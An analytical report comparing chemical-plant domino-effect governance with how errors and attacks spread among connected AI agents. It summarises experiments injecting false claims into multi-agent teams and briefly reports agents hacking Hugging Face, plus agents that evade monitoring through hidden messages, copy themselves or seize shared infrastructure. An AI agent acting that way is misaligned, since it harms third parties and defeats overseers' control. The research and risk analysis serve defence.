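Liability for B's losses makes A invest only if A expects to pay. It must add at least €100,000 a year to A's expected costs, half of B's average annual loss of €200,000. If A had only €300 million left after its own accident, it could pay at most 30% of B's €1 billion loss. Liability would then add at most €60,000 a year, and A would still not invest.

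Proving the cause is also difficult. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. After the fire in Rouen, Lubrizol and its neighbour disputed which side of the fence it had started on. If A thinks B would win its case less than half the time, liability is again too weak to change A's decision.

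The law may not allow the claim. Kunreuther and Heal quote an American ruling under which someone who negligently starts a fire must compensate the owner of the first building but not the owners of buildings the fire spreads to. Such a rule excludes the losses that A already ignores. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that, because disputes are costly to settle, it is better for each party to bear its own losses unless there is clear negligence. Under that system, a company that has met the legal minimum may owe its neighbour nothing, and has no extra reason to do more.

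Insurance has a similar gap, because an insurer normally pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. If A invests, A's insurer saves about €1.0 million a year in expected claims and can cut A's premium by that much, which is less than the €1.1 million A would have to spend. B's insurer saves the other €0.2 million.

A single insurer for both companies would save almost €2.4 million if both invested, so it could require prevention and still leave both better off. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that it could give each company a discount of pL, but the measures they consider cost less than pL. If prevention costs €1.1 million, the insurer would also have to pass on part of the neighbour's saving.

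Competition between insurers could undo this arrangement. Once B has invested, A's expected loss without prevention is €1.0 million. Another insurer could cover A for about that price without requiring prevention, and A would save €0.1 million by switching. This is probably why Kunreuther and Heal imagine the single insurer as a monopoly or a public scheme. Any insurer must also guard against clients who take less care because they are insured, for example by making them bear part of each loss or by inspecting their sites.

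A legal requirement avoids many of these difficulties. If prevention cost €1.1 million a year and the authority made it compulsory, both companies would comply and be better off. But the authority would need a good estimate of the benefit, because the same requirement would make both companies worse off if prevention cost €1.3 million a year.

### Evidence that cooperation reduces accidents

There is very little evidence that any of these arrangements has prevented accidents. The Dutch government encourages chemical clusters to grow, but van Nunen and colleagues found little scientific evidence that companies in clusters are safer than stand-alone companies. Their study was exploratory and could not compare levels of safety. Chen and colleagues say the survey of 24 plants showed that cooperation can lead to a safer working environment, and they call Hazwim very useful for decisions, but they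 give no accident figures for either claim.

Better studies would also have trouble detecting the benefit of a prevention scheme, because accidents that spread from one site to another are so rare. In the worked example, A and B together have such an accident once in 2,500 years. If all 353 domino groups that European authorities had counted by 2008 were pairs like this, Europe would have one about every seven years. If a scheme halved that rate, it would take something like a century of records to tell the improvement from luck. The EU database recorded about 30 major accidents of all kinds a year between 2000 and 2014, and even with that many, Amec Foster Wheeler could not establish whether the number was rising or falling.

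Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring things that happen more often. They could compare how quickly a neighbour's crew arrives in exercises, how many small fires each site has, or how many of the measures recommended in a joint analysis the companies pay for. The last comparison would test underinvestment most directly, since A and B could cooperate well on everything else and still not pay for prevention.

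## How failures spread among connected AI systems

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a company database. Different companies' agents are connected when one agent's output is another's input, or when they share tools, data or an underlying language model.

A failure can pass from one agent to the next, as a fire spreads between tanks, or one cause can hit many agents at once, as a flood can hit several sites. Attackers can use either route. The evidence is much stronger for some links than for others.

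| Link | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| One provider's outage stops many services | Deployed systems |
| Attackers use a company's own AI tool in a theft | Deployed system, within one company |
| An error spreads through a team of agents | Experiments and records of failed runs |
| Different models make the same mistake | Tests of real models, mostly on exam-style questions |
| A small minority changes what thousands of agents do | Simulation |
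| An error spreads from company to company through their agents | Conjecture |

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, put a single false claim into teams of three or four agents and counted how many adopted it. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers classed an agent as infected if it repeated or relied on the claim, but not if it rejected it.

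The teams ran on six widely used software frameworks and were arranged in three shapes. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, a manager agent exchanges messages with workers that don't message each other. In a mesh, all the agents read one shared conversation.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent was infected in every run, and in the sixth an average of 89% were. Having a reviewer on the team did not reliably stop the spread. However, Xie and colleagues had placed the claim in one agent's standing instructions, which agents are designed to follow, so these rates are close to a worst case.

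In a second experiment, the claim arrived as an ordinary message, and the researchers measured how often the team's final result contained the error. They made 60 runs for each combination of framework, type of task and type of message. In most combinations, a plainly stated false claim reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs, although in one the rate was 47%. When the message looked like a legitimate part of the work, the rate rose to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. An agent's accidental mistake would probably spread at a rate between those for the two types of message, because nobody has disguised it but it still looks like ordinary work.

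The spread also depended on where the claim started. In the two star-shaped teams, the infection rate was 100% when the claim started with the manager, but only 10% or 16% when it started with a worker. If these rates are average shares of infected agents, even the worker given the false instructions often stayed uninfected, because one infected agent in a team of four would already be 25%. In one of the two frameworks, the manager calls on one worker at a time, so some of the workers given false instructions may never have had a turn.

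The network's shape alone doesn't determine how often disguised messages succeed. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a star shape, but the messages succeeded at most 52% of the time in CrewAI and at least 98% of the time in LangGraph.

### A formula for the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula that also appears in work on tank fires:

chance that an agent adopts the claim in the next round = 1 − the product of (1 − β × s) over all the agents it reads.

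Here s is the probability that the other agent is infected, and β is the probability that an infected agent's message convinces the agent reading it. The formula is the noisy-OR shortcut from the Bayesian network tutorial. With β at 0.37, the fitted value for a mesh, an agent that reads a message from one infected agent has a 37% chance of adopting the claim, and one that reads messages from two has a 60% chance. As with fires, the formula can't represent two messages that are convincing only together.

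Agents can also drop the claim, with probability δ in each round. From this the researchers derive a rule for when an error grows at first:

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly messages circulate in the network. In a mesh of five agents, each reads the other four, so ρ is 4. The fitted values give 0.37 × 4, or 1.48, far above the δ of 0.025.

The rule fails for one-way chains. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts no growth. Yet when Xie and colleagues passed a harmless codeword down a chain of five agents, it reached about 92% of them. An error in a chain can do harm without multiplying, as long as it reaches the last agent. Xie and colleagues themselves call the rule a heuristic and warn against using it to predict risk.

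They also report that later corrections leave more contaminated work behind, 1.0 rounds for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 for one at step 6. This is true almost by definition, since the measure counts the rounds before the correction, so it doesn't show that late corrections fail.

A message filter stopped most of the spread by splitting each message into single claims, checking them, and sending false ones back to the agent that wrote them. Between 89% and 94% of final results were free of the error, depending on how strict the filter was, compared with 32% when each agent reviewed its own messages. The strictest version used about 4.5 times as much text processing per usable result as self-review. When the filter still checked claims but no longer blocked false ones, only 3% of results were free of the error, about the same as with no protection.

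### Errors that nobody planted

Experiments with planted errors show that errors can spread between agents, but not how often agents' own mistakes do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back from the visible failure to the first error, a median of five steps earlier. In 85 of the runs, the error crossed from one part of the system to another. Most commonly, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and the system then acted on it.

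Some kinds of error travelled further than others before surfacing. In one collection of failures, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, although the second figure comes from only ten cases. Of 29 runs by a system named Magentic-One, 90% contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. The system detected a problem in 41% of the runs but didn't respond effectively.

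All 95 runs had failed, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that an error spreads. The surveys of domino accidents have the same limitation. In 26 of the runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed, so a single chain of errors doesn't explain every failure.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how errors would spread from the behaviour of individual agents. They ran each question twice, once with an injected error and once without, and compared what every agent received and produced. An agent could adopt the error, change it or reject it. They fitted a simple model of each agent's response and combined these models along the routes that messages take. When agents talked back and forth, they treated each turn as a separate point in the network, much as the dynamic Bayesian network includes a copy of each tank for every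 step of a fire.

Across six team structures and three language models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A regression that left out the individual agents reached 0.47. The method is therefore good at finding the set-ups most sensitive to errors, but it can rank them correctly and still get the size of the spread wrong.

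Yu and colleagues also used it to choose which agent should receive extra reference material. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and the amount of text processed rose by 16%. The comparison was with teams that received no extra material, so much of the accuracy gain may come from the material itself rather than the choice of agent.

### Larger networks

Results from teams of four are weak evidence about networks of thousands. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that repeatedly met in pairs and tried to agree on one of two words. They then took populations of 10,000 that had settled on one word and added a minority that always used the other. The table shows how large that minority had to be, in the network with the most uneven connections, to have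 at least an even chance of changing everyone's choice.

| Position of the minority | Share of the population | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 300 |
| Random | 16% | 1,600 |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 3,500 |

A few well-connected agents can therefore matter more than thousands of others, like the tanks with the highest betweenness in a cluster. But the simulation used tables of probabilities that researchers had extracted from four language models, all much older than today's best, rather than live models. The agents' task, choosing between two words, was also much simpler than a business task, where an agent can check a claim against other evidence.

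Estimates for networks that cross company boundaries are mainly theoretical. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) gives a simple estimate in which each compromised agent feeds d others, so up to d^h agents are compromised after h steps. With three recipients per agent and five steps, that is up to 243 agents.

This assumes that every recipient adopts the error. If each adopts it with probability p, the average number of newly affected agents at step h is

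(p × d)^h.

If each affected agent sends its output to three others, and each recipient picks up the error with probability p = 0.5, an average of about 7.6 agents are affected at the fifth step. With p = 0.3, the average is 0.6, and the error usually dies out. The number of affected agents tends to grow if each one passes the error to more than one other on average. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* notes that a summary along the way can weaken a malicious instruction by accident, or reword it so that simple filters miss it.

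Estimates of p from the experiments vary widely. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to runs with planted messages, their value for it, which they call β, ranged from 0.22 to 0.985. The error would grow only if each agent fed at least five others at the lower value, or at least two at the higher value.

More connections don't always make a network more fragile. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a paper on medical agents, cites a study in which decentralised teams absorbed local errors before they spread, while teams with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable. The meshes that reached 100% infection don't necessarily conflict with this, because their agents all read the same conversation, which makes them closer to teams with a shared pool.

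The same work cites an 89% reduction in ethical violations when agents did structured reviews of each other's work. But extra agents don't guarantee fewer errors. According to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), debate among agents doesn't consistently give better answers than simpler methods such as a vote.

### Different models, same mistakes

A company might expect a second model from another supplier to catch the first one's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' errors differ. They used two large sets of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

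| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, measured | 60% | 42% |

Suppose one model checks another's answers and approves those it agrees with. In the first set, it would approve 60% of the errors on questions that both get wrong, instead of 33%. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

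Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and almost 7 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If that still holds, today's models may share more of their errors than the older ones in the study, but this is an extrapolation.

Part of the agreement may have innocent explanations. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even strangers would agree on them more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing a mistake. Questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors, which could explain some of the link between accuracy and agreement.

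Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been rejected fairly, because firms that judge well would also tend to reject the same people. But if the models misjudge someone in the same way, applying to more firms helps that person much less than it should.

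### Outages

Outages are the clearest evidence from deployed systems that one cause can affect many AI services. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), a global Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as police departments, schools and governments. A customer who buys models from both companies as a precaution can therefore still be exposed to an outage at a single cloud provider.

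Most of the year's major outages came from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, not cyberattacks. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) also reports technical causes for a run of outages that November.

A model provider can be the common cause too. Kanchwala reports in *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* that on 24 August 2026, errors across several of Anthropic's Claude models disrupted its chatbot, its coding tool and the interface that other companies' software uses to access the models. Any agent that depended on that interface and had no substitute would have been affected at the same time, whoever owned it.

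It isn't always clear whether outages are linked. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which are run by three different companies, all had problems. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers had identified no common cause. If each service independently had trouble on one day in twenty, all three would have trouble on the same day about once in 22 years. Coincidence would then look unlikely, but the one-in-twenty figure is invented for illustration, so the calculation doesn't show that these outages were linked.

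The three services' failures could have overlapped because they share a hidden supplier. Users could also have left the first service to fail and overloaded the other two, in which case the first failure caused the others. The remedy would be a second supplier in the first case and spare capacity in the second.

A mistaken belief shared by several companies' agents is harder to notice than an outage, because the agents keep working and their agreement can look like confirmation.

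### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance says the theft followed a fake job interview, tampering with a developer tool and the use of an internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The company has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

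Accounts differ on how AI contributed to the Binance theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write software from plain-language requests. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that the FBI blames North Korea and that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive people.

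In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert says Binance's AI tools became part of the hack, which exposed the risks of fake interviews and of security failures in workplace AI.

These views are compatible because they concern different steps. It is harder to tell whether the theft would have failed without the internal AI tool, since attackers who had already deceived an engineer and tampered with a developer tool might have found another way in. The incident is therefore good evidence that an AI tool can be one step in a costly attack, but only weak evidence that AI caused the loss. The known steps ran through a single company's systems, so in chemical-industry terms the incident was closer to an internal domino effect than an external one.

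### General accounts and the sceptical view

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies dangers that arise only when several AI systems interact, or that change form or become much harder to manage when they do. It describes these risks as underappreciated and understudied. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the case closest to neighbouring Seveso establishments, in which an error or malicious instruction from one organisation's agent enters another organisation's network by a route the second organisation can neither see nor control. A malicious instruction could also make each agent that receives it pass it on, like a computer virus.

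Real harm between companies has already occurred in another form. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had coordinated on a message board hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Experts differ on how much weight to give these risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 specialists. One suspected that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents and so lose control. Another thought multi-agent systems mattered mainly because they make other AI risks worse. A third view was that proper controls on deployed systems could deal with dangers such as coordinated cyberattacks.

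The catalyst view fits the Binance theft, where an AI tool was one part of an attack that also relied on a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool. It fits shared errors less well, because a mistake common to most models matters only when many organisations rely on those models.

The experiments give some reason to trust controls, since plainly stated errors mostly died out and the message filter stopped most of the disguised ones. But the researchers ran the whole team of agents and could inspect and block every message. When agents belong to different companies, each company can normally check only the messages that reach its own agents.

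## Which parts of domino-effect practice carry over to AI, and which do not

Neighbouring chemical companies also know little about each other's sites, so EU law requires an authority to examine both. Parts of that arrangement already exist for AI, mainly in finance.

| Step in chemical practice | Closest AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify domino groups | A register of which systems can affect which | Partly, for technology suppliers in EU finance |
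| Exchange information between operators | Companies tell each other what their agents can do | Required information goes mostly to regulators |
| Thresholds and damage models | Tests of how often an agent adopts an error | In experiments, with no agreed unit |
| Follow chains beyond pairs | Audits of a whole AI supply chain | As a proposal |
| Assess the whole group | A joint assessment of many companies' systems | Early work in finance |
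| Distance and safety barriers | Limits on permissions and speed, isolation | Yes, within each company |
| Pay for shared prevention | Liability, or rules set by a shared platform | Mostly as proposals |

### Finding the groups

Under the Seveso Directive, authorities identify sites that could affect each other, while the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, starts from the single model. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from a model's developer to the companies that build on it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also mentions an event that starts a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

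The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Like the quantity that makes a chemical site upper tier, this threshold does not depend on neighbours.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports its chairs' assumption that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under it.

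An amendment in July 2026 delayed most of the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An agent that buys office supplies from another company's sales agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties would not apply to it.

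The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, requires the nearest thing to a register of connections. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and make it available to the authorities, according to RegAlert. The firm ranks its suppliers by how close they are to it, starting at 1 for the closest. It must also list the subcontractors that support critical or important functions, according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*.

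Suppose bank A rents a chatbot that runs on model M, bank B rents a fraud detector that also runs on M, and an insurer buys M directly. None of them knows that the others use M, but an authority that compares their registers can find M in all three.

European supervisors used the registers in this way to designate critical suppliers, as described in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, which functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. The 19 suppliers they chose include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. On 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider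 direct AI supervision* (2026).

A register of contracts is more useful for finding common causes than for finding chains. If a bank's agent negotiates with a customer's agent, neither company supplies technology to the other, so the register doesn't show the link. The register can also miss technology that a supplier uses. If a bank hires a debt collector whose agents run on model M, the bank's register leaves out M, because debt collection is not a technology service. This follows from an official answer by the European Banking Authority (EBA).

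### Links that change daily and don't weaken with distance

A chemical plant stays where it is for decades, but an AI agent can make new connections during a single task. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for and picks a suitable online service as it works. If 1% of the links in a register changed each day, about 97% would change at least once within a year.

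The Italian default distance for sites with missing data suggests a way round this. An AI register could record what each agent has permission to reach, instead of what it reached last week, and assume the widest reach if a company doesn't answer. Permissions probably change less often than connections, but the register would include many links that no agent ever uses.

The use of distance to judge which neighbours are at risk is harder to carry over to AI. A tank has only a few neighbours that matter because heat fades with distance, but a false message arrives intact however far it travels.

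As a result, joining overlapping pairs into groups works for chemical sites but could put almost every company with connected AI systems in the same group. Suppose 1,000 companies have agents that exchange messages, and the links between companies are random. If each company is linked to two others on average, about 80% of them would be in a single connected group, by a standard result in network theory. With an average of three links, the share is 94%. Real links aren't random, but an authority would still need a way to ignore weak ones.

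*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats the level of interconnection as central to assessing such risks, and expects systems in closed environments to pose less severe ones. As a rough guide, an authority could therefore start with the most connected systems, much as analysts rank tanks by betweenness.

### What companies tell each other

Operators in a domino group must inform each other directly, whereas AI developers send most of the required information to the regulator. The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

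It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents are likely to recur.

A Seveso authority has to pass on information that a neighbour needs. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what developers send to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The preamble to the Code's safety chapter recognises that developers may need to share information with companies that build on their models, but an agent can also harm a company that doesn't use the model behind it.

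A useful exchange, by analogy with Article 9 of the Seveso Directive, would cover which model an agent runs on, what it can buy or change, and whom to call when it goes wrong. Whether this is practical depends on the setting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three:

- one organisation governs all the agents
- several organisations share an environment under agreed rules
- agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

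Companies that share an environment could write the exchange of information into their rules. On the open internet, a company may not know whose agent it is dealing with, and so may not know whom to inform. Chemical companies never had this problem, because they can find out who owns the neighbouring site. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing.

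### Thresholds without a unit

Damage thresholds are hard to carry over to AI. An engineer can say that a petrol tank is in danger at 15 kW/m² because heat has a standard unit and steel responds to it predictably. There is no agreed unit for how misleading a message is, and in the experiments with planted errors, the chance that one agent's message would convince another varied widely between set-ups.

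The Code lets a developer rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or place it in a matrix of likelihood and impact, without having to give a number. The developer must normally define measurable risk tiers, but mainly by the model's capabilities. This is like measuring how much ammonia a tank holds without assessing how easily a fire at a neighbouring site could break it.

Failure rates are missing too. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. If a false belief spread through ten companies and someone corrected it before it did harm, it would not count as a serious incident. But under the Code, developers should take near misses into account, which could eventually give them better records than the chemical industry has.

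Finance already collects more incident data. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). That share doesn't measure how often a supplier's failure reaches its customers.

AI has an advantage in testing, because a tester can copy a group of agents and run it many times, while engineers can't repeatedly burn down a tank farm. If an agent adopted none of 300 false messages in independent tests, its adoption rate for messages of that kind would be below 1% with 95% confidence. A series of such tests with increasingly subtle messages would produce the counterpart of a probit curve.

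But the curve would apply only to the version of the agent tested and to the kinds of message in the test. A company can replace the agent's model overnight, and an attacker can write a message unlike any in the test, whereas a tank's resistance to heat doesn't depend on how inventive an attacker is.

### Following a chain when nothing has failed

The mathematics of accident chains carries over fairly well. The noisy-OR formula and the dynamic Bayesian network require only a list of links and a probability for each, whether the units are tanks or agents. Getting the list and the probabilities is the difficult part.

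Another difference is that connected AI systems may go wrong even when every component works as its maker intended. Neumann and Singh give the example of an office mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to the crisis, and a formal report goes on file, so passing stress becomes a serious workplace case.

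A domino analysis starts with a loss of containment and follows one failure to the next. In the chatbot example there may be no failure to start from, so an assessor has to examine how the components work together. Neumann and Singh call for audits that do this alongside tests of individual models, though they offer only directions for research. Such audits are hard to carry out because each company normally sees only the parts it manages. Publishing the model wouldn't solve this, because the database and the classification service could remain hidden.

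*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) provides a graphical language for drawing interacting AI systems and works through scenarios in electricity grids and social welfare. These scenarios correspond to the accident scenarios listed at the start of a quantitative risk assessment, before the analyst assigns frequencies.

Some AI chains could also form loops. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives the hypothetical example of AI controlling the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on. A fault in the control system could then cut off the system's own cooling. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian network, a dynamic one can represent such a loop.

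### Assessing models together

Developers that sign the Code must adopt a safety framework and report on each advanced model before they release it. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes interactions with other AI systems, collusion between them, and conflict or poor coordination. It also lists the potential for chain reactions as a feature of systemic risks.

Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Interaction between AI systems can contribute to any of these, but it is not one of the four. The Code's examples of tests include simulations and mock attacks, but none specifically involves another company's agents. A developer therefore has a reason to run such a test but no explicit instruction to do so.

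The published frameworks may not show whether developers assess other companies' agents. Under the Code, developers need to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. Such an assessment could therefore be in the version that the AI Office receives but not in the public one.

Each developer also decides whether the risks from its own model are acceptable, so ten developers could all decide that they are without anyone having assessed their models together. The July 2026 amendment extended the AI Office's supervision to certain systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to White & Case, but those are still one company's products. Article 9 of the Seveso Directive has a similar gap, which Italy partly fills with its integrated safety study.

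Joint assessment may matter even more for AI, because shared causes may do more harm than errors that spread from one system to another. Suppose 100 companies use agents to check invoices, and each agent wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent ones. If the same fraudulent invoice goes to all 100 and the agents err independently, the chance that at least ten approve it is about 1 in 13 million. If the agents share a model and always err together, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 100 companies approve and pay it. Both cases average one wrong approval per fraudulent invoice.

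These 100 companies need not be connected to each other, so a search for domino groups wouldn't find them. Financial authorities have started to look for this kind of exposure. A European Central Bank paper found that firms relying on the same AI technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

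### Barriers between agents

Safety barriers carry over better than thresholds. Limiting an agent's permissions resembles keeping less ammonia in a tank, because it reduces the harm a failure can do. Isolating an agent from outside systems serves the same purpose as distance between sites. The Code also suggests measures for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

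A rate limit, which caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, works like fireproofing because it gives people time to respond. If a faulty agent makes 1,000 wrong payments an hour and staff notice after 15 minutes, it will have made 250. With a limit of 20 an hour, it will have made 5. But 100 agents with the same fault would still make 500 between them. Limiting each agent doesn't limit the total number of wrong payments, just as limiting each fire doesn't limit the total heat reaching a tank from several fires.

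Barriers can also share a weakness with whatever they protect. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of its tasks and a message filter misses one in ten of those errors, so an error gets through in 0.5% of tasks. If the filter runs on the same model as the agent and misses six in ten, the figure is 3%. A second filter on the same model might add very little, as a fifth backup at the same height would have added little at Crosby.

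The comparison with fireproofing fails when a system can adapt, because an agent that finds one route blocked may try another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* discusses agents that evade monitoring by coordinating through hidden messages, and groups of agents that copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure. A barrier's past success against accidental errors is weak evidence that it would stop such behaviour. Methods for defending against deliberate attacks are a better model, even when no human attacker is involved.

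Operators can disconnect software much faster than they can empty a tank. But disconnecting a model that thousands of companies depend on stops an error from spreading and also causes an outage for all of them. A company that plans to disconnect a faulty model needs a substitute ready, preferably one that doesn't share the fault.

### Who would pay

The incentive problem carries over almost unchanged. Suppose a filter on a company's outgoing messages costs €100,000 a year and saves the company €40,000. It also saves 50 other companies €5,000 each. The filter is worth €290,000 to all of them together, but no single company would buy it.

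A platform where the companies' agents meet could require the filter as a condition of entry, much as the operator of an industrial park can set conditions for its tenants. This is an inference from chemical parks. It would work only where such a platform exists, and on the open internet the 50 beneficiaries may not know that they benefit.

Liability is the other main option. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear liability law, which has to deal with accidents too large for ordinary compensation. It usually holds the plant's operator liable regardless of fault, which avoids long disputes about the cause. That would help with AI, where Neumann and Singh expect it to be hard to trace which component contributed to a result. But a nuclear plant has one obvious operator, while with AI the developer, the company that built the agent and the company that used it could each claim that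 another was responsible.

### Whether duties on each system are enough

Those who favour assessing the whole ecosystem argue that no single organisation's controls can prevent some failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of such failures, and Neumann and Singh argue similarly for auditing interactions.

Others would rely on controls on individual systems, a view that also came up in the survey of specialists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, but that doesn't mean duties on each model are enough. An open letter that Uuk describes calls first for full enforcement of the existing rules. It also calls for the EU to be able to check what developers declare about themselves, since the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

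A good argument for this approach is that every link has a company at each end, and each company can check what its agents send and receive. Ordinary cybersecurity already includes limited permissions, identity checks and monitoring, which would have been relevant to several steps of the Binance theft. Duties on individual companies also make clear who is responsible, which is why some Seveso inspectors prefer separate safety reports.

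Such duties alone could contain errors that spread, if they were strict enough. In the simple model of spread, an error dies out only if each agent's chance of adopting it is below 33% when every agent feeds three others, or below about 3% when every agent feeds 30. Each company can meet the standard on its own, but someone has to look at the whole network to work out what it should be.

Duties placed on each system separately work less well against shared causes. All 100 companies in the invoice example could pass the same test with the same 1% error rate and still fail together. DORA addresses this by also letting European supervisors inspect its 19 critical suppliers, request information from them and issue recommendations. Each bank remains responsible for managing its own dependence on them.
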